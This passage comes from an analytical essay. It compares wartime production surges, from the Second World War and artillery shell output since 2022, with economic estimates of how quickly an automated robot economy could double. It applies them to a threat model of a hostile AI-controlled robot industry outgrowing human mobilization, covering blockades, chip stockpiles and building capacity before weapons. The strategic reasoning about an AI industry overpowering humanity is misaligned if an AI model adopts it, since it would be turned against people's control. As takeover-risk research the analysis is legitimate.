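American output rose by about 10% in 1944, when the government was largely choosing to make less of some things. According to Harrison's 1998 survey, American production of tanks and self-propelled guns fell from 38,500 in 1943 to 20,500 in 1944, and production of artillery and other guns fell by half, while production of combat aircraft rose from 54,100 to 74,100. Field dates the peak of economic mobilization to November 1943, seven months before the Normandy landings. Donald Nelson, who chaired the War Production Board, said in 1944 that there had never been an overall shortage of manpower, only local ones. Consumer spending kept rising, and the government never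 directed workers into industrial jobs.

Not all of the American slowdown was deliberate. In November 1943 the War Manpower Commission, which allocated labour, reported that production was tending to level off throughout the war economy. The War Production Board attributed this to causes such as "overall production fatigue" (quoted in an earlier draft by Ilzetzki, *Government Purchases and Plant-Level Productivity*, 2020). Long working weeks had begun to hold output back. The country also lost 13.5 million working days to strikes in 1943, three times as many as in 1942. Even so, Harrison concludes that the United States never came near mobilizing too much. Its peak output is therefore a lower limit on what it could have produced.

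Britain ran out of people. By 1943, 45% of its workforce was in uniform or in war-related industry. Harrison estimates that the country could sustain at most about one defence worker for each soldier, with two more workers supplying both with food, clothing and other necessities. Recruiting more soldiers would have left the army short of weapons or the defence workers short of food. Churchill had capped the size of the ground forces in March 1941 for this reason. Munitions output was $11 billion in both 1943 and 1944, and by 1944 almost 40% of Britain's armaments came from overseas.

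The Soviet Union reached its limit earlier. It more than doubled munitions output between 1940 and 1942 while losing much of its territory, but by the end of 1941 disorder in steel, coal, electricity and transport threatened the war effort. Planners then had to put workers and materials back into these industries. Output kept rising, by 14% in 1944, as the economy recovered and American aid arrived.

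German war production started late and was still growing by 26% in 1944, so it did not level off before the economy collapsed. It had stood still between 1940 and 1941, when Germany was relying on the Blitzkrieg to win before its enemies could mobilize. Harrison's 1988 article attributes the late start to divided authority and to reserves of labour that Nazi officials refused to release. His 1998 survey instead finds that the civilian economy had given up a great deal early in the war, and that any slack lay in wasteful use of resources inside the arms industry. After the Normandy landings the army began conscripting armaments workers. Heavy bombing and invasion from east and west then brought the economy down, and total output fell by 29% in 1945.

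The Allied blockade cut Japan and Italy off from imports of fuel and materials that neither country could replace. In 1944 Japan raised its war share from 43% to 76%, and the next year its total output fell by almost a quarter. Italy's war share never exceeded 23%, and its production of combat aircraft peaked in 1941.

None of these countries held its peak for long. Britain and the United States stayed near theirs for about two years before the war ended, and the Axis economies collapsed. In the earlier example of a tenfold surge and yearly doubling, humanity would have to stay at its ceiling for seven years, longer than any surge in the Second World War lasted. People might not accept that much sacrifice for so long, and machinery outside the war industries would wear out. But in seven years a country could also build far more new factories and equipment than any country did in the 1940s.

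### Applying the identity today

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that military spending in 2024 was about 2.5% of output worldwide and about 3.4% in the United States. If the United States raised its share to 45%, the highest it reached in the Second World War at constant prices, and total output did not change, its military spending would grow about thirteenfold. At the same share, world military spending would grow eighteenfold, and that of a country already spending 5% would grow ninefold. An eighteenfold surge would delay the crossover by a little over four doubling times.

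These figures are best read as upper bounds. The United States reached 45% by putting millions of unemployed people to work, so civilians gave up very little. An economy near full employment would have to take nearly all the resources for such a surge from current civilian use. A rise from 3.4% to 45% with no growth would cut American civilian output by 43%.

The identity also treats all output as equally convertible. Manufacturing employed 26% of the American workforce in 1944 and employs a far smaller share now. A car factory can switch to making armoured vehicles, but a hospital or a software company, which also contributes to national output, owns little that could make weapons. Its staff could retrain, but they would need factories, which take time to build.

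Many modern weapons are also slow to make in quantity. *European Defence Readiness* (2025) examines how quickly European industry could restore weapons stocks to 1990 levels. It finds that submarines, large warships and combat aircraft take especially long because they require expensive, highly specialised plant. Tripling the submarine budget would at first mostly add to the backlog of orders.

The bound applies to military output as a whole, and growth in a single product can far exceed it. American factories built 309 tanks in 1940 and 29,500 in 1943, about 95 times as many. This was possible because the country had a large car industry to convert and had previously made almost no tanks, only 35 between 1918 and 1933.

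## Production surges since 2020

No major industrial economy has mobilized on the scale of the 1940s since, so most of the evidence on whether one still could comes from smaller increases in the output of particular goods. Denain and Rivière looked for cases in which a sudden outside shock forced makers of complex goods to expand quickly. They compare four cases from the Second World War with two from the war in Ukraine, and give the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock. The last two columns below are calculated from theirs.

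| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | After ÷ before | Multiple after three years at the later rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 22 |
| American tanks | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 89 |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| American synthetic rubber | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 101 |
| American and European artillery shells, since 2022 | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
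| First-person-view drones worldwide, since 2022 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

The change in the growth rate does not by itself determine the total multiple. Growth in American tank output and in modern shell output sped up by the same factor, 1.7. But three years at the faster rate multiplies tank output 89-fold and shell output only fivefold, because tank output was already growing 2.57-fold a year before the shock. The surge ceiling in the crossover formula is a total multiple, so it is comparable to the last column.

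Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks speed up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, and that the faster growth can last for years if the demand does. That range excludes synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing and took four years to become an industry even with heavy government funding. It also excludes drones. The worldwide figure for drones understates the surge in the Ukraine war, where artisan workshops grew into an industry making more than two million drones a year.

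They apply the range to robots and estimate that output of established types such as industrial arms could double every 10 to 16 months after a shock. People would still be building these robots, so the estimate indicates how quickly humanity could acquire them, not the doubling time of a self-replicating industry. The authors are unsure whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic. Demand for robots that could do most manual work might exceed demand for anything in the table, but wartime governments could order whole industries to switch production. Production rose in all six cases, so they cannot show how often attempted surges fail.

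### Artillery shells since 2022

The 155 mm shell is the standard artillery round of the United States and its allies. American plants made about 14,000 a month before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the Army set out to make 100,000 a month by October 2025. By March 2026 the plants were making 36,000 a month, according to a Pentagon Inspector General report described in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). The Army confirmed that the figure was unchanged in July, according to the Polish outlet Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*. Production may have stalled, since an earlier article, Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*, put output at 40,000 a month.

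Europe started from a similar level and has grown faster. According to Defence24, the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said European capacity had risen from 300,000 rounds a year in February 2022 to about two million. In February 2026 he put production of 155 mm shells at over two million a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). That would roughly meet the EU's target for the end of 2025, although the target was for capacity rather than production.

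Factories may produce less than their capacity. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for industry, refused to give production figures in January 2024 because they were confidential, according to SpaceWar. He also used a different starting point, saying that Europe made 500,000 shells a year in March 2023, according to Nordot's *EU Commissioner*.

Russia's increase appears to be larger than either. Estonian intelligence estimates that Russian output of artillery ammunition rose from 400,000 rounds in 2021 to seven million in 2025 (Defense News, 2026). The 2025 total includes mortar rounds and rockets. Howitzer shells made up 3.4 million of it, according to *Russia ramps up shell production in preparation for next war* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026).

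The next table converts these figures to monthly rates. The last column shows the multiple over three years if growth is steady, for comparison with the wartime surges.

| Producer | Before the surge (per month) | Latest figure (per month) | Multiple so far | Three-year multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 155 mm | 14,000 | 36,000 (March 2026) | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Europe, 155 mm, mostly capacity figures | 25,000 | 167,000 (February 2026) | 6.7 | 4.1 |
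| United States and Europe together | 39,000 | 203,000 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Russia, all artillery ammunition | 33,000 | 583,000 (2025 average) | 17.5 | 8.6 |

Breton's starting point gives almost the same result for Europe, a fourfold increase in just under three years. If European factories used only two-thirds of their capacity in 2026, the combined three-year multiple would be 2.7 instead of 3.4. Both figures are below the 4.9 implied by Denain and Rivière's growth rate, perhaps because growth was faster in the first years of the war.

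A 3.4-fold production surge would delay a robot industry's flow crossover by about 1.8 doubling times, and a surge as large as Russia's three-year increase in ammunition output would delay it by about 3.1. Russian ammunition output doubled roughly once a year for four years, as fast as many researchers expect a robot industry to grow. But the estimate of Russian output comes from a foreign intelligence service and covers only one class of goods.

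Russia also had a stockpile to draw on while its production grew. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service estimates that Russia held up to 20 million rounds before the invasion and fired most of them in the first two years. Its forces used up to 60,000 rounds a day in the spring of 2022, then generally 10,000 to 15,000 as they rationed what was left. Production exceeded use in 2025, at about 19,000 rounds a day, but only after Russia had greatly reduced its firing.

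### What held shell production back

A finished 155 mm round needs a steel body, an explosive filling, a fuze and a propellant charge, and separate factories often make them. The component in shortest supply therefore limits total output. In the United States, this was the steel body, which the Inspector General called the limiting factor for reaching 100,000 rounds a month, according to Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026).

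The Army had counted on a new plant in Mesquite, Texas, to make 30,000 shell bodies a month. The plant cost $469 million, but by March 2026 it had not made one that met the specifications. The operator, General Dynamics, had adapted machinery designed for an older shell, the M107, to make the slightly longer and heavier M795. Altman (2026) explains in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* that officials knew the process was unproven but expected it to be quicker than ordering new machinery. The company has since agreed to invest its own money, and the Army now plans for the plant to make 20,000 bodies a month.

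Two older plants also missed their goals. Breaking Defense reports that a factory in Scranton, Pennsylvania, was making 15,000 shell bodies a month instead of 35,000 because of problems upgrading its equipment, and one in Canada was making about 10,000 instead of 15,000. A third plant, in Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, met its goal with 21,000. Together the three made about 46,000 bodies a month, more than the 36,000 finished rounds, so some later stage must also have been slow. The Army had indeed missed its goal for filling and packing shells. It expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 a month by December 2027, but it will need more bodies to use that capacity.

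The Mesquite plant is an extreme example of a construction lag. The Army issued the contract in November 2022, and forty months later the plant had produced nothing usable. A robot industry that doubled every year would grow tenfold in that time. But a robot industry could fail in the same way, because Mesquite was meant to be highly automated and a modest change in the product was enough to stop it from working.

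European producers were short of gunpowder and propellants, explosives, shells and testing capacity, which the European Commission (2025) lists as the bottlenecks its subsidies address. Kubilius also warned in December 2024 that European firms were unlikely to expand much without long-term contracts, according to The Kyiv Independent. Without them, a firm that builds a factory for a war may be left with unused capacity when the war ends. OSW's *ASAP* (2023) reports that Nammo, a Norwegian manufacturer, planned to raise output from about 10,000 shells a year before the war to 200,000 in 2028, but by September 2023 its own government had ordered only 35,000, the first such order in 30 years.

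The Estonian service attributes most of the growth in Russian output in 2022 and 2023 to the reopening of idle plants, and most of the growth since then to heavy investment in new capacity. Output rose by 56% between 2024 and 2025, so it had not yet levelled off.

### How far existing factories can surge

*Industrial Mobilization: Assessing Surge Capabilities* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), examines how long American industry would take to replace the country's entire stock of main weapons. It uses two production rates from Pentagon budget documents. The peacetime rate assumes one eight-hour shift, five days a week. The surge rate is the highest a contractor could reach with existing or already planned tooling.

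Factories cannot reach the surge rate at once, so the study assumes that they work at the peacetime rate for a lead time first. If I is the inventory to replace, P the peacetime rate, S the surge rate and L the lead time in years, the replacement time is

L + (I − L × P)/S.

Replacing the inventory of 639 Apache attack helicopters would take 4.8 years with a production surge, compared with 6.5 years at the peacetime rate of 98 a year. The surge has a lead time of one year, during which the factory still makes 98 helicopters. It then makes the other 541 at 144 a year.

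For the 38 major programmes with usable data, the average replacement time was 13.8 years at the peacetime rate and 8.4 years at the surge rate. The median fell from 10.2 to 7.2 years. Three shifts a day should in theory triple output, but many programmes lacked the factory space or tooling for it. In 1999, the average at surge rates was 6.6 years. The study attributes the increase since then to mergers and cost-cutting that removed spare capacity.

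A replacement time depends on the size of the inventory, so it does not directly measure the surge. But if the typical lead time is one or two years, the averages correspond to output rising by a factor of only about 1.7 or 1.8, which would delay a flow crossover by less than one doubling time.

This is best read as what a country could do before it built or converted any factories. The data are also rough. Some programme offices seem to have estimated their surge rate by tripling their peacetime rate, and one reported a surge rate for trailers four times its one-shift rate, although a day has only three shifts. The paper corrects errors where possible and excludes nine major programmes as anomalous.

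### Complex weapons and simple ones

Cancian and colleagues give several reasons why converting civilian industry would be harder now. Stealth aircraft need special materials and manufacturing processes that civilian factories lack, and new workers on classified weapons need security clearances. An F-35 fighter has 300,000 unique parts, and replacing the roughly 1,000 made in Turkey took years after the United States expelled the country from the programme. Cancian and colleagues also compare the 4,000 B-29 bombers that America built in three years with the 440 F-35s delivered by 2019, but this exaggerates the difference because nobody tried to buy F-35s at a wartime pace.

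Even ammunition can be complex. A contractor delivered only 1.5% of the new multi-purpose tank rounds it was due to deliver between 2021 and 2026 (Peck, 2026, *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell*).

Factories can make simpler weapons in much larger numbers. In The Irish Times' *Europe is losing arms race and must abandon ‘haute couture’ missiles* (2026), Kubilius contrasts Europe's "haute couture" missiles with Ukrainian ones that are merely good enough. He said that Ukraine was ready to make about 700 of its Flamingo cruise missiles in 2026, while the whole EU made fewer than 300 cruise missiles. The Pentagon used a similar approach during the Iraq war to get armoured trucks that could withstand roadside bombs. According to the CSIS study, the Pentagon set few requirements, relied on existing designs, tested the trucks while factories were already making them, and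 had twelve firms start production. The drawback was that the fleet had at least fifty variants to maintain.

A weapon's simplicity does not fully explain how quickly its production can grow. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) compares four American missiles, chosen to include some whose output barely rose. Between 2022 and 2024, production of the advanced PAC-3 MSE air defence missile more than doubled, while production of the simpler Javelin anti-tank missile rose by only 14%. The Army had bought more than 1,000 PAC-3 MSEs between 2015 and 2021, and the manufacturer had begun expanding its factory in 2019. Javelin production had been running close to the minimum needed to keep the line open.

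The Stinger anti-aircraft missile did worst. The United States had not bought one for 18 years, some of its parts were no longer sold, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble it by hand had retired. Officials expected missiles ordered in May 2022 to arrive no earlier than mid-2026. Four types of missile are a small sample, but they suggest that orders placed before a crisis affect how quickly production can surge at least as much as the weapon's complexity does. A simple weapon with no working production line may take longer to surge than a complex one whose factory is already expanding.

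Neither the United States nor Europe shifted much of its economy into war production to achieve its increases. The U.S. Army spent $4.5 billion on making 155 mm shells between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026). That is less than 0.01% of American output a year, compared with the roughly 40% that went to the war in 1944. A government prepared to close car plants could give shell makers far more workers, steel and machine tools than they have had since 2022, although it would still have to wait for new forging lines to start working.

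## Economic models of how fast an automated economy could double

The wartime surges since 2020 multiplied output two- to ninefold over three years, enough to offset roughly one to three doublings of a robot industry. The doubling time is harder to establish. Researchers have had to calculate it from how much equipment today's industries need to produce more equipment, and most of their estimates are about a year. That figure applies better to a rich country that has automated its whole economy than to a robot base fighting on its own, which would probably take longer to double.

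### Two quick estimates

In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates of how quickly robots and their factories could first double. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI systems to control it.

The first model compares the value that factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had produced only new buildings and equipment, they would have matched the existing stock in 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1, years. New plants would start producing before then, and this compounding would shorten the doubling time to 17 months, though wear on the equipment would lengthen it again.

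Davidson and Hadshar then correct the figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and about half the cost of making equipment is human labour, which robots would have to replace at some cost. They think the gain from running factories day and night outweighs the labour costs. They reach an estimate of "roughly 1 year or less" by also assuming that AI control would make production two to four times as fast. Without that assumption, the estimate would stay near two years. They base it on how far the best workers and firms outperform the average, but some firms do better because they own better equipment, which the robots would have to build.

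The second estimate is how long a robot takes to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, so a robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

The robot's price is based on its maker using an existing factory and spreading the factory's cost over, say, ten years. If the industry doubles every year, it has to build a new factory for each year's growth, and the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. Builders would also have to finish factories in weeks instead of one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar judge that these problems mostly disappear if the doubling time is about two years, so they raise their estimate of the doubling time to one to two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because AI could do the design and management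 work that makes up part of a robot's present cost.

They rightly put less weight on this second method, because it values a robot's work at human wages, which would fall once robots were plentiful. This can be misleading. Under Binder's assumptions, a robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy still takes about a year to double because robots soon stop being the scarce input.

Davidson and Hadshar do not reconcile these results with the "few years" they give at the end of the same note. Their reasons to expect the shorter figure are that people would help make the robots and companies would convert existing factories, but a robot industry at war with humanity could not count on either. If it started at 1% of human output and faced a tenfold surge, a doubling time of three years would put the flow crossover at year 30 instead of year 10.

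### How the input-output method works

Binder replaces the single ratio for manufacturing with a list of what each industry needs. An economy with only two industries, metal and machines, is enough to show the method.

Suppose one machine can either produce 2 tonnes of metal or build 4 new machines each year, and each new machine contains 2 tonnes of metal. To build 100 machines a year, the economy needs 25 machines to build them and another 100 to produce the 200 tonnes of metal. So 125 machines build 100 more each year. If a tenth of the stock wears out annually, 12.5 of the new machines are replacements. The other 87.5 increase the stock by 70%, so this economy's von Neumann growth rate is 0.7 a year and it doubles in about a year.

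The economy can grow this fast only if four-fifths of its machines make metal. If only half did, they would produce 125 tonnes, enough for 62.5 new machines. The stock of machines would grow by only 40% a year, and most of the machines that build other machines would be idle until the economy shifted more machines to making metal.

The same accounting works for any number of industries. If x is the list of their yearly outputs, then

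x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

A represents the goods each industry uses up, such as the metal in each machine, and D represents the replacement of worn-out equipment and buildings. B represents the equipment and buildings each industry needs per unit of yearly output, and g is the growth rate. For the machines in the example, the equation is 100 = 0 + 12.5 + 0.7 × 125. Only one mix of industries lets every output stay positive and grow at the same rate, and that rate is the highest the economy can sustain.

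In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solves this equation for 398 American industries, using the input-output tables for 2017 and official records of the capital each industry owns. He adds two new industries, robots and data centres, to replace human workers. Roads, water systems and public power plants count as capital too. He assumes that the economy reinvests its entire output and that it doesn't trade, so it has to make everything it uses. He also keeps production methods as they were in 2017, although an automated industry would surely change them.

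| How long machines run | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time | Doubling time if robots and computing cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as they do now | 0.56 | 15 months | 25 months |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.72 | 12 months | 20 months |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.79 | 10.6 months | 18 months |
| Every hour of every week | 1.26 | 6.6 months | 12 months |

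The rates of 0.53 and 0.71 in the earlier crossover calculations come from a coarser version of the model with 71 industries. Longer running times raise the growth rate because each machine makes more before it wears out. Binder assumes that machines age at the same speed regardless of use. If they wore out in proportion to use, the round-the-clock rate would fall by only about 0.025.

He repeated a simpler version of the calculation, with free labour and 45 industries, for other rich countries. Doubling times ranged from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable. The United States figure was 1.3 years, so American data do not seem unusually favourable. These countries use similar technology and all the estimates share the method's assumptions, so their agreement is only weak evidence that those assumptions are right.

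In an economy growing at the maximum rate, machinery would make up 17% of output, up from 1.1% today. Construction would rise from 4.7% to 19.5% and raw metal from 0.6% to 6.7%, while robots would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Even if robots and computing cost nothing, the round-the-clock growth rate would rise only from 0.79 to 0.85.

### What lengthens the doubling time

The next table shows how several changes affect the round-the-clock case. The last column applies the crossover formula to a robot industry that starts at 1% of human output and is compared with a tenfold surge.

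| Change | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (months) | Flow crossover (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10.6 | 8.8 |
| Poorer metal ores | 0.77 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| Oil and gas need five times the capital | 0.58 | 14 | 11.9 |
| All power from nuclear plants, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 | 13.8 |
| All power from solar panels with four-hour batteries, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 | 15.4 |
| Lags of 0.1 years for equipment and 0.5 for buildings | 0.66 | 13 | 10.5 |
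| Lags of 0.5 years for equipment and 2 for buildings | 0.46 | 18 | 15.0 |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 | 15.0 |

The costs of robots and computing are guesses about products that do not exist yet. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body can do the physical work of four full-time employees and that one server, costing $425,000 with its share of the data centre, can do the mental work of 130. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. In Binder's own results, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips adds more than seven months to the doubling time, which is hard to reconcile with the statement in his later article that such an increase would not significantly affect the growth rate.

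Metal is a smaller problem. Miners dig the best ore first, so they need more equipment per tonne as an economy grows. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times. Fast growth mostly requires steel, and iron ore is abundant, but copper is harder to find. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. If the economy grew tenfold, the figure would fall to about 0.15%. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses.

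Oil would run out sooner. Binder estimates that about 1,500 billion barrels remain, and that building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion. That is not enough oil to reach an economy five times today's size. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last longer.

A robot industry that started at 1% of the world economy would be far from these limits, since it would have to double more than six times before it used as much ore and oil as the world does now. Getting access to ore and oil is a more immediate problem. Davidson and Hadshar point out that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved their mines. A besieged industry would have fewer deposits and substitutes within reach.

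An industry without oil or gas fields would have to run on electricity from other sources, which would lengthen its doubling time to around a year and a half. Even that is optimistic for solar power, because the calculation assumes that factories run around the clock but includes only four hours of batteries, which would not last the night.

If an industry doubles every d years, a construction lag of L years has the same effect as needing 2^(L/d) times as much material. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average lag is about half the construction time. A half-year lag for buildings therefore corresponds to a year of construction. Most factories today take one to two years to build.

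Several of these obstacles would occur together. Binder's combined estimate doubles the capital needs of mining and fossil fuels, and adds lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The growth rate falls to 0.59, a doubling every 14 months. He intends the extra capital to cover both poorer ores and a switch to renewable power. But the extra capital alone lowers the rate only from 0.79 to 0.70, while his separate calculation for solar power with batteries gives 0.45. Adding the same lags to the solar case gives a rate of roughly 0.40, or a doubling every 21 months, and would put the flow crossover at about year 17.

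If people consumed as much of the output as standard economic theory predicts, the combined rate would fall further, to 0.32, and doubling would take 26 months. This reduction applies to an automated industry that serves people, including one that humanity might build for its own defence, but not to a hostile industry, which would have no people to provide for. In Binder's example of two countries that start out equal, after two years the one that reinvests everything produces twice as much as the one that reinvests half.

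### A small automated sector fed by the wider economy

The growth rate alone does not give the time a new industry needs to become large, because that also depends on how much it receives from outside. The peacetime model in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, in which investors feed a fully automated sector, gives a formula for this time. If the sector starts with nothing, receives a fraction f of the existing economy's output, Y, each year and reinvests everything it makes, its capital K grows by

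dK/dt = gK + fY.

If the existing economy stays the same size, the solution is

K = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Let κ be the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year. The sector's output equals that of the rest of the economy, and total output has doubled, when K = κY. Substituting this and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/f).

With g at 0.6 a year and κ at 3, this gives 4.5 years if f is 13% and 12.5 years if f is 0.1%, close to Binder's five and twelve.

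The formula also applies if the outside supply stops. Suppose the sector receives 0.1% of output for two years and then nothing. When the deliveries stop, it produces only 0.13% as much as the rest of the economy. But it catches up after 13.1 years, just seven months later than if the deliveries had continued. Stopping them after one year would delay it by 16 months, and stopping them after three months would delay it by more than three years. The earliest deliveries matter most because they have the longest time to multiply. If the sector could already make everything it needed, a blockade would therefore have to begin very early to make much difference.

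### Rebalancing a whole economy

This simple model treats all capital as interchangeable, but a real economy has to expand its industries in the right proportions. American industry today resembles the two-industry economy whose machines are in the wrong industries. Binder calculates, industry by industry, the fastest way to correct this while keeping consumption at its present level.

Given enough time, the fastest way to produce almost any product is to build up the combination of industries that grows fastest, then switch to that product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long enough trip saves time by taking the motorway even if it is out of the way. The theorem supports the earlier conclusion that a robot industry expecting a long contest would make few weapons at first.

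Production of machinery and metal doubles within months, because the United States makes so little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Among the essential industries, energy output takes the longest to double, because energy is already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. The table shows how long each doubling of energy output takes.

| Conditions | First doubling (years) | Second doubling (years) |
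|---|---|---|
| Machines run as long as they do now | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Machines run around the clock | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Around the clock, half-year lag, 50% of output saved | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Around the clock, half-year lag, 30% saved | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Around the clock, one-year lag, 30% saved | 6.7 | more than 3.3 |

The estimates in the first two rows omit construction lags and hold consumption at today's level. Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling once lags and realistic saving are included. The second doubling is faster because by then the economy has built the industries it lacked.

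Converting existing assets would save a few months at most. The country has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but most of it is either in use or, like housing, of little value for making factories. Conversion helped more in the Second World War, when it supplied most of the increase in weapons, because a car plant could make tanks using existing power stations and steelworks. Doubling the whole economy requires building more of those too.

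### A base cut off from the economy

A hostile robot base designed for growth would avoid some of this delay. If it had every industry it needed, it could begin near the maximum growth rate.

Binder writes that an automated sector needs no inputs from the rest of the economy. This is true in his calculation because the sector contains every industry in the tables, but it is a demanding condition to meet. In the two-industry example, a base with machine builders but no metal producers would stop growing when its metal ran out. A real base would also need bearings, lubricants, insulation and thousands of other products, and a shortage of any one of them could halt it.

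The method also assumes that industries work equally well at any size. One per cent of American output is about $300 billion a year, roughly the output of Finland, and no country of that size makes everything its industries use. A steelworks or chip plant a hundredth of the normal size would need more capital per unit of output, if it could work at all. A small, isolated base would probably grow more slowly than the American economy in Binder's tables, at least for its first few doublings. His estimates apply better to a case where the AI systems have taken control of a large country's industry.

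### Whether chip-making would hold growth back

Advanced chips are an obvious candidate for the missing product. Every automated worker needs computing power, chip plants are among the most complex factories, and a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Growth might then depend on how quickly that supply chain can expand.

Binder's figures suggest this need not slow a large economy much. Data centres make up only 0.5% of output at maximum growth, so an economy could afford to spend far more on them. If chip plants took three years to build while the economy doubled yearly, their materials would in effect cost eight times as much. Even if that applied to everything in a data centre, data centres would take up about 4% of output.

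This reply addresses cost, but the objection is partly about whether extra spending can speed up such a complicated supply chain at all. The input-output tables cannot settle that, because they record average purchases by broad industries and would not show a bottleneck at one supplier. Binder's result also depends on how efficiently AI systems use chips. If they needed a hundred times as much computing as he assumes, chips would become a large part of the economy.

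A base cut off from chip suppliers could use stockpiled chips for a while, since chips are small and easy to store. If it had ten times as many as it needed at the start, it could double a little more than three times before running out. A base that started at 1% of humanity's original output would therefore reach only a tenth of that output.

### Tasks that resist automation

Many growth economists expect a much slower change, because they think people will keep doing some tasks for a long time. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe an economy in which output requires many different tasks, which they call "weak links". Even if machines do most of these tasks very well, the ones that people still do limit total output.

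Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of automation to about seventy years of American data. They found that machines improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people did, and that most of the benefit of automation came from moving more tasks from people to machines. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, almost all later productivity growth would have disappeared. In their projection, accelerating automation raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, compared with steady growth. They call these numbers very preliminary. They asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated, and they expect to revise that step.

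Binder argues that output could still rise twentyfold if people had to do one task in twenty. That is the limit in the strictest case of the weak-links model, where production needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. The limit is higher if producers can partly make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of the others. For example, suppose that output is the harmonic mean of twenty tasks, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one half. If machines do unlimited amounts of nineteen tasks and all the workers move to the last, output can rise 400-fold.

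The two sides therefore disagree mainly about timing. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines take over tasks gradually, at a pace based on the past, while Binder starts from full automation. In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, machines also end up doing every task, and growth becomes explosive. In another, people keep a few tasks forever, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve. Output per person is much the same in both for the first 75 years, so in their model it would be hard to tell from economic statistics which one was coming. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a post sharing an interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since the likelihood depends mostly on whether full automation happens.

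Neither the twentyfold nor the 400-fold limit applies to a robot industry without human workers. If every task is essential and robots can't do one of them, output falls to zero. However, such an industry has fewer tasks to automate than a whole economy. Binder notes that it needs construction, machining and assembly, but not doctors or babysitters.

### What economists count as explosive growth

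Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to very rapid growth and concludes that none decisively rules it out. It puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

They consider regulation an especially serious objection because governments could restrict the development and use of AI, but think this would require lasting cooperation around the world. Regulation could prevent people from building a dangerous robot industry, but would not restrain one that had already turned against them. The objection that people may prefer goods and services from other people does not apply to an industry without customers. Shortages of land and energy, which investment cannot quickly relieve, would affect a hostile industry at least as much as a peaceful one.

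Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a single year. An economy growing by 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years, so someone could expect explosive growth and still think Binder's yearly doubling is far too fast. With a 1% start and a tenfold surge, doubling every 2.6 years would put the flow crossover at about year 26.

In one of their models, computing that does the work of one person costs $15,000, and growth passes 30% a year if society saves at least a fifth of its output. They find that delays in investment reduce predicted growth only slightly. Binder finds a larger effect because the economy in his model grows faster. A one-year delay makes capital effectively 30% more expensive at 30% growth, but twice as expensive in an economy that doubles every year.

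## Whether the doubling time could fall to months

Most of the estimates that put the doubling time at about a year assume that industries keep the production methods they used in 2017. If robots did all the work, engineers would design factories differently, and the industry might learn to build faster as it grew. Binder's case for doubling every four to eight months relies mostly on methods that factories have used at some time since 1947. The case for doubling every few weeks is weaker because it relies on untested designs, extrapolated learning and comparisons with animals.

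### Factories designed without workers

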